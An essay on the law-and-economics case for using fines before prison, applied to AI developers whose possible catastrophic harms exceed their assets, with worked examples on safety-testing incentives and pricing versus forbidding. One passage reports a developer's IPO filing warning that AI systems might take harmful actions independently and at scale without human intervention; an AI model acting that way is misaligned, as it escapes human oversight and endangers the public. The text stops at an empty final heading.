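# Fines before prison: setting penalties for AI harms too large for a firm to pay

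## How economists compare fines and prison

Economists who study law enforcement ask which harmful acts by people and firms a state should penalise, how heavily and in what form, and how much it should spend on catching violators. A penalty can be a fine, damages that a court sets above the victim's loss, or a prison term. Since the late 1960s, economists in the field have mostly agreed that the state should take money first, up to everything the offender owns, and only then consider prison, because a fine moves money from one holder to another while a prison term uses up labour, buildings and years of somebody's life.

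Using fines before prison is hard to apply when a harm is so large that the offender could never pay for it. A company that builds advanced AI systems might cause such a harm. Economists analyze these cases with a very simple model of an offender, and almost everything else in the theory depends on that model.

### An offender who calculates

A person or firm is deciding whether to do something harmful. The act would bring the offender a gain, g, and do others a harm, h. The chance of punishment, p, is the probability that the authorities detect the violator, prove responsibility and enforce the penalty. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by p. The offender acts only if g is larger than the expected penalty.

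In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2003) gives the example of a firm that owns $100,000 and could spend $10,000 on a precaution that would prevent $25,000 worth of pollution damage. If the state caught every polluter and fined each one $25,000, the firm would buy the precaution. But pollution is hard to trace, and in the example the probability of being caught is only 5%. The expected fine is then $1,250, which is less than the $10,000 the firm saves by polluting, so it pollutes. No fine would be large enough to deter the firm, because even if the state took everything it owned, the expected penalty would be 5% of $100,000, or $5,000.

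Prison can be added to the same comparison by giving it a money value. Let f be the fine, x the prison term in years, and a the loss, in money, that the offender considers equal to a year in prison. The offender then acts when g is greater than p(f + ax). A firm cannot go to prison, so for a firm, ax applies to the people who run it. If an act causes harm only with probability q, the gain should be compared with the average harm, qh. If the state punishes only after harm occurs, the offender also multiplies the expected penalty by q.

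People have long disputed whether real offenders reason this way. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham (1789) answered the objection that passion does not calculate by asserting that "all men calculate", some more exactly than others. He thought people calculate most when they are motivated by money. On that view, the model should fit firms best. Shavell is more cautious, because enforcement agencies seldom publish the odds of punishment and people handle small probabilities badly, sometimes inflating them and sometimes ignoring them. His caution applies with some force to an AI catastrophe, where the probabilities may be small and there is no past record to learn from.

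### Gains, harms and the cost of punishing

Economists judge a penalty by its effect on social welfare. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) defines social welfare, in essence, as the gains people get from their acts, minus the harm those acts do and the costs of catching and punishing violators. When Shavell's firm pollutes, it saves the $10,000 cost of a precaution and does $25,000 of damage, so welfare falls by $15,000. If the precaution had cost $40,000, polluting would have raised welfare by $15,000, because preventing the damage would have cost more than the damage itself.

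Many readers will object to the first term because it counts the wrongdoer's gain, and some economists object too. Polinsky and Shavell reply that leaving the gain out would not change much of the analysis. Society would want more deterrence, perhaps complete deterrence, and so would favour higher penalties and more detection.

Under the welfare measure, underdeterrence means that expected penalties are so low that people commit acts whose harm exceeds their gain, as the polluting firm does at p = 5%. Overdeterrence means that penalties lead people to give up acts that would have done more good than harm. For example, if the firm with the $40,000 precaution were certain to be fined $50,000 for polluting, it would spend $40,000 to avoid $25,000 of damage. A sensible state will tolerate some underdeterrence, since catching the last few violators can cost more than the harm they do.

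### Where the money goes

Fines and prison differ in the last item of the welfare sum, the cost of punishing. If the firm pays a $25,000 fine, it loses $25,000 and the treasury gains $25,000, so the payment itself uses up no resources. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, a reprint of his 1968 paper) described fines as "basically just transfer payments". Becker calculated the cost of a punishment by taking the offender's loss and adding what the punishment costs everyone else, or subtracting what they gain. For a fine, the loss and the gain cancel, apart from the expense of collecting it.

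Unlike a fine, a prison term takes earnings and freedom from the offender without giving anyone else an offsetting gain. The public also pays for guards, supervisors, buildings and food. If a is the value of what a prisoner loses in one year and b is the public cost of holding one prisoner for a year, a term of x years costs society (a + b)x.

The US Bureau of Prisons, in its *Annual Determination of Average Cost of Incarceration Fee (COIF)* (2025), put the average cost of holding a federal inmate at $47,162 a year in fiscal 2024, or $129.21 a day. This is only a rough guide to the public cost of imprisonment, because it excludes what the bureau calls activation costs and because adding one prisoner to a half-empty building would cost less than the average. It also leaves out the prisoner's own loss. If an executive would pay $500,000 to avoid a year in prison, a one-year sentence and a $500,000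 fine deter that executive equally well, but the sentence costs society about $547,000 and the fine costs almost nothing. Most of the difference is the executive's own loss, which doesn't appear in prison budgets. Becker expected this loss to be larger for people who could earn more outside prison.

Economists conclude from this gap in cost that a state should use fines as fully as possible before it adds any prison time. The premise is a simplification, because Polinsky and Shavell concede that finding and seizing the assets of someone who resists payment costs money, and a fine can do further harm when the person facing it is averse to risk.

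### Attitudes to risk

A risk-neutral offender cares only about the expected value of a penalty. Shavell compares a 20% chance of a $1,000 penalty with a 40% chance of a $500 penalty. Both have an expected value of $200, so a risk-neutral person would be indifferent between them. A risk-averse person would fear the $1,000 penalty more, because losing the second $500 hurts more than losing the first. Heavy but unlikely penalties therefore deter risk-averse people more than lighter, likelier ones with the same expected value. Economists also count the unpleasantness of living under such a threat as a loss of welfare.

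Experienced judges often hold that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity. Becker noted that, in his model, this could be true only if offenders like risk. Shavell offers a simpler explanation, which is that a very large penalty may fail to deter people because they could never pay it.

Economists usually treat firms as risk neutral because shareholders can spread their money over many companies. The assumption looks weaker for a young firm whose founders have most of their wealth in it, and weaker still for a manager who risks prison.

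### From Bentham to Becker

Montesquieu and Beccaria had already written about punishment in a broadly economic spirit, but a modern economist would more readily recognise the rules Bentham set out in 1789. He held that the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence. It must also grow as it becomes less certain, which is an early form of the modern fine multiplier, 1/p, where p is the probability of punishment and the multiplier offsets the chance of escape. And it should be no heavier than these purposes require, because the legislator ought to prevent harm with as little burden as possible.

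In the following chapter of the *Introduction*, Bentham called punishment "in itself an expense" and judged monetary penalties the most frugal kind, because somebody else gains what the offender loses. He added that the recipient's pleasure is not in general equal to the payer's pain. Modern economists mostly leave out this qualification and count a dollar the same whoever holds it, which allows them to treat the cost of a fine as zero.

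Economists then largely neglected the subject for nearly two centuries. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, date its revival to Becker's 1968 paper. Bentham had taken the chance of punishment as given and asked how severe the punishment should be. They identify Becker's innovation as treating that chance as something the state chooses through its spending on police, courts and equipment. Becker wrote society's loss from crime as the sum of three things: the harm of offences less the offenders' gains, the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of the punishments carried out. The best policy is the mix of detection and punishment that minimises this sum. Becker also assumed that criminals have the same basic motives as other people but face different benefits and costs.

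Others then relaxed his assumptions one at a time. Polinsky and Shavell showed in a 1979 paper that the best fine is generally below the maximum when offenders are risk averse, and in a 1984 paper they worked out how to combine fines with prison.

Becker wrote that "fines cannot be relied on exclusively whenever the harm exceeds the resources of ..." and that the state must then add prison or some other punishment. If fines became the normal penalty, he suggested, a criminal would be someone who had done harm and could not pay for it, whatever the act. The offenders he had in mind were mostly poor. In his example, a rich man buys a car and a poor man steals one, and the poor man goes to prison because he cannot pay the "fine" that the rich man paid as the car's price.

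### When the bill is larger than the offender

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay its full liability. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how such a party behaves. Someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000 will treat it like one costing $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. The most the state or victims can collect is the offender's wealth ceiling, w, so any penalty above w adds no deterrence.

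His other example is closer to the present problem. An electric utility with assets of $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't, because it bears so little of the risk, and it may then spend too little on safety. For example, if the worst accident would cost $5 billion, a safety system that lowers its probability from 2% to 1% would prevent $50 million of expected harm. But the system is worth only $1 million to the utility, which can lose no more than $100 million. If the system costs $10 million, the utility will not buy it, even though society should want it to.

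Even one of the most valuable firms in the world can be judgment-proof, or unable to pay what it owes, if the disaster is large enough. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this idea to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and describes being judgment-proof as a cap on the losses a firm has to worry about. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours a form of compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the remedy. But the cap exists whatever the remedy, because a firm can't pay more than it has.

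When Anthropic, one of those companies and the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, among them the possibility that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The company also acknowledged that losses from a catastrophic incident could be more than insurers can cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). These passages show that a leading developer regards harms of this size as possible enough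 to disclose. They are not evidence of how likely a disaster is, because securities law obliges a company to list its risks and lawyers have every reason to list too many.

What, then, should a state do when the harm exceeds everything the offender owns? Becker's short answer was to add prison or some other punishment. The longer answer depends first on whether the fine really should come before prison, and after that on a series of decisions:

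1. Should the law put a price on the risky conduct, so that a firm willing to pay may go ahead, or should it forbid the conduct?
2. How large should the fine be, given the harm and the chance of punishment?
3. How much should the state spend on better detection, and how far can it rely on heavier penalties instead?
4. How much money could anyone actually collect from the firm?
5. Can the law make money penalties reach further, for example by requiring insurance, or by charging firms extra for near misses, meaning small harms from conduct that could also have caused a catastrophe?
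6. If all of that still leaves the expected penalty too low, would the threat of prison for the people in charge deter enough to be worth its cost?

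## Why the fine comes first

Becker wanted the state to use fines "whenever feasible", partly because prisons are expensive. The United States spent about $1 billion on prisons and other corrections in 1965, not counting most of what the offenders themselves lost. He also thought fines were easier to set correctly. To set a fine, officials need to know what the offender gains, what harm the offence does, and what it costs to catch and convict people. To set a prison term, they also need to know how strongly offenders respond to longer sentences. That response matters because the public may have to pay to imprison anyone whom the threat of prison fails to deter, while collecting a fine uses almost no resources. Becker took the bitter arguments over capital punishment as a sign of how hard this response is to measure.

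Becker also valued fines because they compensate victims, among whom he counted the rest of society as well as the people directly hurt. A fine equal to the harm leaves them no worse off. A prison term gives them nothing, and they have to pay for the guards. No one tries to rehabilitate people who have paid a fine, but people go on resenting ex-convicts, and the law often restricts what they may do after release. Becker thought this was because ex-convicts have not in fact "paid their debt to society".

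Critics complained that fines let people buy the right to offend. Becker replied that every punishment is a price, and that six months in jail is the price of stealing a car, measured in time instead of money. He agreed with the complaint that no sum could make up for murder or rape, and treated it as one case of a wider limit: fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender owns. Even then, he wanted the state to collect as much as it could in fines first, for instance by letting offenders pay in instalments.

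The limit on what a firm can pay weakens some of his reasons for fines more than others. A firm whose assets are worth a tenth of the harm it caused can compensate for only a tenth of that harm, so the argument from compensation mostly fails. The argument from resources still holds for every dollar the state can collect, and the formal proof depends on this argument.

### Swapping prison time for money

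The proof in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) takes only a few lines. As before, a person acts only if the gain is larger than p(f + ax). Prison costs society p(a + b)x for each person who acts. Fines are transfers, so they drop out of the welfare sum.

Suppose the best policy combined a prison term with a fine below the offender's wealth. For example, an offender who owns $100,000 might face a one-half chance of a $60,000 fine and a year in prison. The offender would pay $40,000 to avoid that year, which would cost the public $50,000. The expected penalty is half the sum of $60,000 and $40,000, or $50,000.

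If a fine of $100,000 and no prison replaced this, the expected penalty would still be $50,000, so exactly the same people would commit the act, with the same gains and the same harm. The chance of punishment would also be the same, so detection would cost no more or less. Only the cost of prison would change, falling to zero from $90,000 for each offender punished, or $45,000 for each person who committed the act.

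All of the saving goes to the public. If an offender's fine rises by $40,000 and the prison term is shortened by an amount the offender values at $40,000, the offender is no better or worse off. The treasury collects the extra $40,000 and saves $50,000 in prison costs.

Other figures would give the same result. Whenever the fine is below wealth and there is some prison time, the state can shorten the term slightly and raise the fine by a for each year it removes. This keeps p(f + ax) constant and saves p(a + b) per year removed for each person who acts. The best policy therefore never combines prison time with a fine below wealth.

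The state can replace prison time with a higher fine only until the offender's money runs out. If the offender owned only $80,000, the state could raise the fine to $80,000 and cut the prison term to six months, and the expected penalty would still be $50,000. The proof does not show whether the remaining six months are worth imposing.

The proof also assumes that the person who pays the fine is the person who would go to prison. In a company, these are usually different people. Shareholders pay for a larger corporate fine, so it can replace a year in prison as a deterrent to an executive only if the company passes the loss on to the executive, for instance through lost pay or dismissal. For companies, the proof is a strong reason to prefer the cheaper of two penalties that deter equally, but it is much harder to work out how large a fine would replace a year in prison.

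### Three results that look alike

Economists draw three conclusions from this model that are easy to confuse because each can sound like "take everything the offender has". They rest on different assumptions and imply very different penalties for small harms.

The multiplier formula applies when the state cannot change the chance of punishment. The fine should then equal h/p, the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If the harm is $30,000 and the chance is one half, the fine is $60,000. An offender with $100,000 keeps $40,000 and does not go to prison. The formula holds only if offenders are risk-neutral, fines cost nothing to impose, and offenders have enough wealth to pay. If the harm were $80,000, the formula would give a fine of $160,000, but this offender could pay only $100,000.

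The **maximum-fine result** applies when the state chooses the chance of punishment as well as the fine. The state could raise the $60,000 fine to $100,000 and cut the chance of punishment from 50% to 30%. The expected fine would stay at $30,000, and the state would spend less on detection. By this logic, the state should keep raising the fine until it takes everything the offender has, even for a $30,000 harm. The result assumes that offenders are risk-neutral, that fines cost nothing to impose, and that officials can set the chance of punishment separately for each kind of harm. But as Polinsky and Shavell explain in their 2005 survey, one patrol or audit often uncovers both large and small violations. Cutting back on patrols or audits would weaken deterrence of the large ones, whose fines are already at the maximum. Where a single chance of punishment covers many harms, the multiplier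 formula applies again to the small ones.

The swap proves the **fines-first rule**, which holds for any chance of punishment, whether or not the state can choose it. The rule requires that the extra fine cost society less than the prison time it replaces, that the state can see the offender's wealth, and that it can adjust both penalties for that offender at roughly the right exchange rate. The rule applies only if a state is considering prison, in which case the state should take the money first. It is therefore consistent with a modest fine and no prison.

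For a catastrophe, all three results set the fine at everything the offender owns, because the harm divided by the chance of punishment is far more than anyone's wealth. The fines differ for ordinary violations, so an official who mistook the fines-first rule for the maximum-fine result might take the whole value of an AI company over a breach that did $30,000 of harm.

### Unequal wealth, fear of risk, and threats nobody carries out

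Polinsky and Shavell's 1984 proof first assumed that everyone had the same wealth. They then divided people into a poorer and a richer group with the same chance of punishment. Suppose the harm is $60,000, the chance is one half, and the groups own $50,000 and $500,000. The poorer offender pays everything, but the expected fine is only $25,000. The richer offender should pay $120,000, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm. Taking the other $380,000 would overdeter. The fines-first rule still holds within each group, because the state can make the same swap of prison time for a larger fine whenever an offender facing prison has money left.

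The case for using fines before prison also holds when offenders are averse to risk. Risk aversion does undermine the case for the maximum fine, because it favours lower fines and a higher chance of punishment. But replacing prison time with a larger fine does not change the chance of punishment, so an offender who is indifferent between the two combinations of fine and prison once caught faces no more risk under one than under the other.

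D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach note one exception from earlier work. If risk-averse people choose how serious an offence to commit, and the gain, harm and fine all grow in proportion, the best policy can combine prison with a fine below the maximum.

The order of fines and prison also doesn't matter if the threatened penalty is large enough that everyone obeys the law. Nobody then goes to prison, however long the threatened term, so replacing prison time with a larger fine saves nothing. In their survey, Polinsky and Shavell conclude that in this case any mix of fines and prison that secures compliance is as good as any other. The order matters again once some people break the law anyway or courts convict some who did not.

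### When collecting the fine costs money

The analysis so far leaves out the cost of imposing a fine. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, add a cost k for each fine the state imposes. The offender caused that cost too, so the best fine rises from h/p to h/p + k. If a polluter does $10,000 of harm, faces a one-half chance of punishment and costs the state $3,000 to fine, the best fine is $23,000. The expected fine of $11,500 then covers the harm and the expected $1,500 of enforcement.

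A fixed cost of this kind hardly affects the choice between fines and prison. Once the state is fining someone, it can add $40,000 to the fine without paying k again. A cost that grows with the fine could reverse the order, for example if offenders fight harder and hide more because more is at stake. In that case, the best fine in the 1990 model falls below h/p + k.

Polinsky and Shavell collected figures that suggest how large such costs would have to be. In the 1980s the US tax authority spent about 10 cents for each extra dollar it raised by screening returns for discrepancies, and 20 to 35 cents for most kinds of audit. In 1989, an unusually lucrative year, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, spent about 10 cents on fraud enforcement for each dollar of penalties and repaid profits.

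Prison looks expensive compared with a fine. In the worked example, a year in prison imposed a $40,000 loss on the offender and cost society $90,000, or $2.25 per dollar of deterrent. Even for the executive in the previous section, who would pay $500,000 to avoid a year in prison, the cost is about $1.09 per dollar. Prison would come before the fine only if collecting one more dollar in fines used up more than a dollar of resources.

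Collecting a fine seems unlikely to cost more than the prison time it replaces for most of a large firm's assets. This is more plausible for the last of them, after years of litigation over money in foreign subsidiaries, especially if the fine also hurts employees and customers who did nothing wrong. The agencies' figures are averages, so they cannot rule it out. They do suggest that "exhaust the fine" should mean collecting until the next dollar costs more to collect than the prison time it replaces, which may happen somewhat before the offender's last dollar.

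### When offenders can hide their money

Fining people is harder when the state cannot observe their wealth, because they can hoard cash, move it offshore, or transfer it to relatives and related companies, and then claim they cannot pay. One remedy is to audit some of these claims and punish the people who lied. According to the Polinsky and Shavell survey, the best fine for lying equals the original fine divided by the chance of an audit. If the original fine is $60,000 and the state audits a quarter of the claims, a liar should pay $240,000.

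Where audits are too expensive, the state can use prison to separate offenders who can pay from those who can't. *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment When Wealth is Unobservable* (Polinsky 2006) studies two groups of offenders whose wealth the state cannot tell apart. Suppose offenders in one group have $50,000 each, those in the other have $200,000 each, and a year in prison is as bad as losing $75,000 for either. The state sets a fine of $200,000. Anyone who claims to be unable to pay it pays $50,000 and serves slightly more than two years, for a total loss just above $200,000. Rich offenders therefore prefer to pay the full fine, and poor offenders go to prison mainly to keep rich ones from pretending to be poor.

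If the state would have used only fines had it been able to see everyone's wealth, hidden wealth does harm because the state must either let the rich underpay or imprison the poor. Polinsky finds that hiding wealth makes no difference if the state would have used both fines and prison anyway. The sentence the poor already faced would have been long enough to make the rich choose the larger fine.

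D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach (2022), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment Revisited*, dispute this last result and a more familiar idea behind it, that prison is for people who cannot pay. They agree that when the state can observe wealth, everyone's fine should equal everything they own. But they find that the best prison term is then either zero or the longest available, and that the rich should often get the longest one.

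Their earlier draft, *On the Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (2021), includes an illustration whose parameters make the reason visible. Read the units as thousands of dollars. The act does $800,000 of harm, and people's gains from it are spread evenly between nothing and $1 million. The chance of punishment is one half. The longest sentence is as bad for the offender as losing $1.3 million, and it costs the public half as much again. Working the sums for two levels of wealth gives these results, where the social loss is an average over everyone in the group, including those who obey the law:

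| | Owns $100,000 | Owns $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only: share who commit the act | 95% | 70% |
| Fine only: social loss per person | $261,000 | $105,000 |
| Fine and longest sentence: share who commit the act | 30% | 5% |
| Fine and longest sentence: social loss per person | $278,000 | $40,000 |

Prison costs society something only when somebody serves the sentence. Adding a prison term to a large fine deters nearly all the richer people, so few go to prison. Adding one to a small fine still leaves 30% of the poorer group offending, and imprisoning those the state catches costs more than the extra deterrence is worth. A medium sentence would be the worst choice for the richer group. One equivalent to a $400,000 loss would raise the social loss from $105,000 to $175,000.

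This is consistent with the fines-first rule, since in every cell of the table the offender has already lost everything they own. But it undercuts Becker's expectation that the rich would pay and the poor would go to prison. He was comparing people who could pay the fine in full with people who could not. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that everyone's wealth is below h/p, so nobody can pay in full. Even the richest defendant would be unable to pay the full fine for an AI catastrophe.

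The result depends on how gains are distributed across potential offenders, which nobody has measured for this kind of act. The model assumes that as penalties rise, each small increase deters a larger share of the people not yet deterred. That holds for bell-shaped distributions but not for those with a long tail of very large gains, where a medium prison term, like the ones in Polinsky's model, may be best. In a second illustration, where large gains are rarer and prison costs the public less, the poorer offender gets the long sentence. The gains from cutting corners on a powerful AI system could plausibly have a long tail, so the finding is best taken as a warning against assuming that wealthy defendants never need the threat of prison.

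When offenders can hide their wealth, the pattern reverses. If total penalties rose with wealth, rich offenders would pose as poor ones, so the total has to stay level or fall as wealth rises. The poor then serve most of the prison time. D'Antoni and colleagues think this result brings the theory closer to real enforcement, and they count it as a welfare loss.

Other departures from the rule come from limits on what the state can know or do. Garoupa and Mungan (2019), in *Optimal Imprisonment and Fines with Non-Discriminatory Sentences*, start from the fact that courts cannot tailor a sentence to every level of wealth. If everybody faces the same prison term, the state cannot shorten it for rich offenders alone, and it may be efficient to use prison while some offenders still have money left to pay fines. D'Antoni and colleagues also mention work in which officials know more than the public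 about how harmful an act is, and choose the costlier punishment to show that they are serious about the harm. Regulators of AI might be in that position, which would give them a reason to use prison unrelated to the offender's ability to pay.

### The rich pay and the poor go to prison

Many people reject the fines-first rule as unfair because, when two people commit the same offence, one can pay a fine while the other goes to prison for being poor. This objection matters in practice, since in one study that Becker cites, about half of the people convicted of minor crimes could not pay their fines.

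Becker accepted that his system would punish "debtors", but argued that they differ from ordinary borrowers. A lender agrees to a loan and can check the borrower or ask for security first, but the victim of a crime never agreed to become a creditor and had no chance to take such precautions. Becker added that any market economy already treats people differently according to what they can pay.

Becker also argued that whether prison is a fair substitute for a fine depends on how much prison time replaces how much money. A week in prison instead of a $10,000 fine would, if anything, be unfair to the rich. Because prison is costly to society, the best sentence for someone who cannot pay should hurt less than the fine would have. If the fine is $100,000 and an offender with no money values avoiding a year in prison at $40,000, the equivalent sentence would be two and a half years, and Becker's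 argument calls for a shorter one.

Actual law did not follow this advice. In 1965, New York allowed up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $1,000 for its more serious class of minor offences. At those maximums, a day in prison was equivalent to a fine of less than $3. Becker thought such rates might explain why people saw the system as unfair to the poor.

Leniency towards offenders who cannot pay is hard to sustain once offenders can hide money. If people who say they cannot pay receive a lighter total penalty, everyone has a reason to say it. Polinsky's scheme works only because the sentence for not paying is heavy enough that offenders prefer to pay. The argument that the poor would be punished more lightly therefore holds only where the state can tell who is poor. It is stronger for a public company, which must publish audited accounts, than for a person who keeps cash at home.

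Another response is to vary the fine with the offender's wealth. Bentham wanted a fine to take the same share of each offender's fortune. Becker disagreed, because the harm does not depend on who caused it. *Fines for Unequal Societies* (Dari-Mattiacci, Immordino and Russo, 2024) reports that a quarter of the 196 countries surveyed use some form of day fine, which rises with the offender's wealth, for moderate offences. In the paper's model, a uniform fine works best for small harms and a day fine for moderate ones, and introducing day fines reduces the need for prison. The largest harms in the model still require nonmonetary penalties.

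D'Antoni and Tabbach (2024) do not regard it as discrimination when a richer offender loses more than a poorer one simply because the richer one has more to take, since no official has decided to treat them differently. That seems reasonable for fines but is less persuasive for prison, where a judge has to decide which offenders serve time.

When the offender is a company, the complaint about unequal treatment shifts to the decision-makers, who may keep their freedom and their savings while the firm pays. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a corporate fine often falls on shareholders and customers, whom few would hold responsible for the harm. Someone who cares about fairness might therefore want to know what the responsible individuals lost, for example through a demotion, before deciding whether the fine punished anyone who deserved it.

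## Choosing whether to price a harm or to forbid it

The fines-first rule specifies which penalty to use up first, but not what the penalty is for. A fine can be meant to make a firm pay for the harm it does, leaving it free to continue if the conduct is worth more than that, or it can be meant to stop the conduct. These aims require fines of different sizes, and officials need different facts to set each one correctly.

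### A slope and a cliff

The legal scholar Robert Cooter named the two kinds of penalty in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is money that people pay for doing what the law permits, while a sanction is a detriment that the law attaches to doing what it forbids. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), which summarises Cooter's article for the journal *Regulation*, describes him as trying to join two traditions. Legal philosophers, who saw law as commands backed by threats, overlooked that officials cannot run an economy efficiently by giving orders. Economists saw law as a list of official prices and overlooked that some misbehaviour shouldn't be allowed even if people pay for it.

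Under a price, a firm that does slightly more harm pays slightly more, but under a sanction, it faces the whole penalty once it goes even slightly over a set limit.

In an invented example, an AI developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model that might cause a catastrophe with $10 trillion of harm. (A million deaths would come to that at $10 million each, roughly the figure American regulators use when weighing small risks of death.) Each week of safety testing costs the developer $500 million in delayed sales. The first week cuts the expected harm by $5 billion, the second by $3 billion, the third by $1.2 billion, the fourth by $800 million and the fifth by $300 million. Later weeks achieve almost nothing. The developer ought to test for four weeks, because the fifth costs more than it saves. Those four weeks cost $2 billion and lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage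 points, which cuts the expected harm by $10 billion.

The state could charge the developer, before release, for the expected harm that remains. Or it could require four weeks of tests and impose an expected fine of $10 billion on any developer that does less. Officials will often get such amounts wrong, so the table shows the developer's cheapest choice when the charge is too low or too high.

| Size of the charge, compared with the right amount | Weeks of testing under a price on expected harm | Weeks of testing under a fine for doing less than four |
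|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 1 | 0 |
| One quarter | 2 | 4 |
| One half | 3 | 4 |
| Right | 4 | 4 |
| Double | 5 | 4 |

Under the price, any mistake in setting the amount changes how much the developer tests. Officials can get the fine wrong by a factor of four and the developer will still test for four weeks. According to Cooter, a typical sanction is more than enough to deter most people, so few are close to changing their minds, and a moderate change in its size or frequency makes little difference. People do respond to changes in what the law requires, so this developer would test for only three weeks if the law required three.

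In the top row, once the expected fine falls below the $2 billion cost of complying, the developer stops testing altogether, because running only two weeks of tests would not reduce the fine. Cooter's finding that people respond less to the size of a sanction than to the size of a price therefore holds when the expected fine is well above the cost of complying. When the expected fine is only just above that cost, a small drop can end testing, which makes the sanction more fragile than a price.

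### What officials know

Cooter bases his advice on where mistakes do damage. If officials can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much care is best, they should charge a price for the harm and let each firm work out the best level of care. If they know what good conduct looks like but can't measure the harm, they should set a standard and punish anyone who violates it. If they could learn either fact at some expense, he would have them learn the one that costs less to find out.

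Existing law uses both prices and sanctions. Strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm however careful it was, works as a price, while negligence, under which it pays only if it took too little care, works as a sanction. Cooter's test for doubtful cases, as summarized in *Regulation*, is that a price usually varies with the harm and ignores the offender's state of mind, while a sanction usually depends on the state of mind and need not vary with the harm. By that test, a fine that doubles when executives knew of the danger is a sanction, whatever the statute calls it.

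Shavell lists what officials must find out under each rule, and his list favours pricing only if the state waits for the harm to happen. A court applying strict liability after an accident needs to know only the size of the harm. A court deciding whether a firm was at fault also needs to know how likely the harm was and how much the firm benefited from the act. If the state charges for the risk in advance, it has to estimate both the probability and the size of the harm, and it can observe neither.

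Nobody can be confident about the right standard of conduct for advanced AI either. Suppose officials require two weeks of tests in the example when four would be best. The developer stops at two, leaving $2 billion of expected harm that another $1 billion of testing would have removed. If officials require eight weeks, the extra four waste about $1.7 billion. Under a vague standard such as "reasonable care", firms unsure of what is required may take many more precautions than necessary, since each one lowers the chance that a court will find against them. This excess caution is a real expense for ordinary products, but it seems tolerable where the alternative is a small chance of a million deaths.

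### Harms that money cannot make good

Pricing works best when a payment fully compensates the person harmed. If a developer's software corrupts a customer's accounts and the developer pays for the repair and the lost time, the customer is no worse off, so nobody has grounds to object. If the developer still has a gain left over, the act was worth doing.

A payment for mass death does not compensate the victims, because they are dead. The developer's gain and the victims' loss can still count toward the same welfare total, but a positive total no longer means that the developer could have compensated the victims.

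The harm is also very hard to value. Becker reproduced figures for 1965 that put the cost of crimes against persons in the United States at $815 million. The figure for murder included the victims' lost earnings but, as Becker pointed out, not the value that society places on life itself. A price based on lost earnings would be almost nothing for killing someone who had retired. The $10 million in the example comes from a better method, based on what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, but few people would accept $10 million to die for certain. The method's implications are even less clear for a disaster that kills most of a country.

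A large enough catastrophe might leave no one to compensate, no working court to collect a fine and no solvent developer to pay it. The lack of anyone to compensate would not by itself weaken deterrence, since a developer that expects to lose $100 billion has the same reason to be careful whether the money goes to bereaved families or to the treasury. But if no court could collect the fine and no developer could pay it, the chance of punishment would be lowest for the harm the penalty was meant to prevent.

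A good objection to forbidding is that states already accept some deaths from roads and power stations because preventing every one would cost too much, and that a ban on all risk of death would stop most technology. Forbidding also requires valuing lives, since somebody set the four-week line by weighing tests against deaths. But a ban depends less on the exact value. In the example, any value of a life between about $6.3 million and $16.6 million leads to the same four weeks, whereas a price would have to change with each revision of the figure. Pricing remains the better choice for ordinary harms that a firm can repair and a court can measure, and a state can price those while forbidding the conduct that risks a catastrophe.

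### Harm as the target, or gain

To price an act correctly, the state should make the expected penalty equal to the harm to everybody except the offender, without subtracting what the offender gained. Economists do subtract the gain when they measure the damage from an offence. *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations* considers basing the penalty on that measure for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high. The penalty would then be the deadweight loss, the part of the customers' loss that nobody gains, which is $50 in the article's example. If such a cartel also took $100 from its customers as profit, the correct penalty would be $150. A fine of $50, even if it were certain, would leave the cartel $50 better off, so it would carry on.

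To stop an act, the state has to make the expected penalty larger than the offender's gain, however large the harm. This is a major practical advantage when the harm could be catastrophic, because the gain from skipping a precaution is usually far smaller than the harm it might cause.

The developer gains $2 billion by skipping the tests. If the state would catch and punish it half the time, a fine of more than $4 billion would deter it, and a firm worth $100 billion can pay that. A penalty based on harm would not deter it, because after a catastrophe the state could collect at most $100 billion, a hundredth of the harm. The first week of tests would cost $500 million and reduce the developer's expected payment by no more than $50 million, so the developer would not test at all. Shavell illustrates the general point with an act that has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. A penalty for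 the act itself requires the offender to own only $100.

However, the fine should not be set just above the gain. Shavell describes an act that earns the offender $1,000 and does $1 million of harm. If a court sets the fine equal to the gain but estimates that gain at $950, the offender still comes out $50 ahead and does the act, despite the $1 million of harm. He therefore prefers penalties equal to the harm even when the purpose is to stop people. If a rule punishes only wrongful acts and courts can tell which acts those are, a penalty above the harm does no damage either, because a firm that complies never pays it. If courts make mistakes, a very large fine may frighten firms away from useful work.

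In the example, an expected fine of $10 billion, equal to the expected harm from skipping the tests, would still stop the developer if officials had underestimated its gain by a factor of four. But a developer racing to be first to market might gain far more than $2 billion by skipping tests. If it stood to gain over $50 billion and expected to escape punishment half the time, no fine it could pay from its $100 billion would stop it.

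### When a violator is willing to pay

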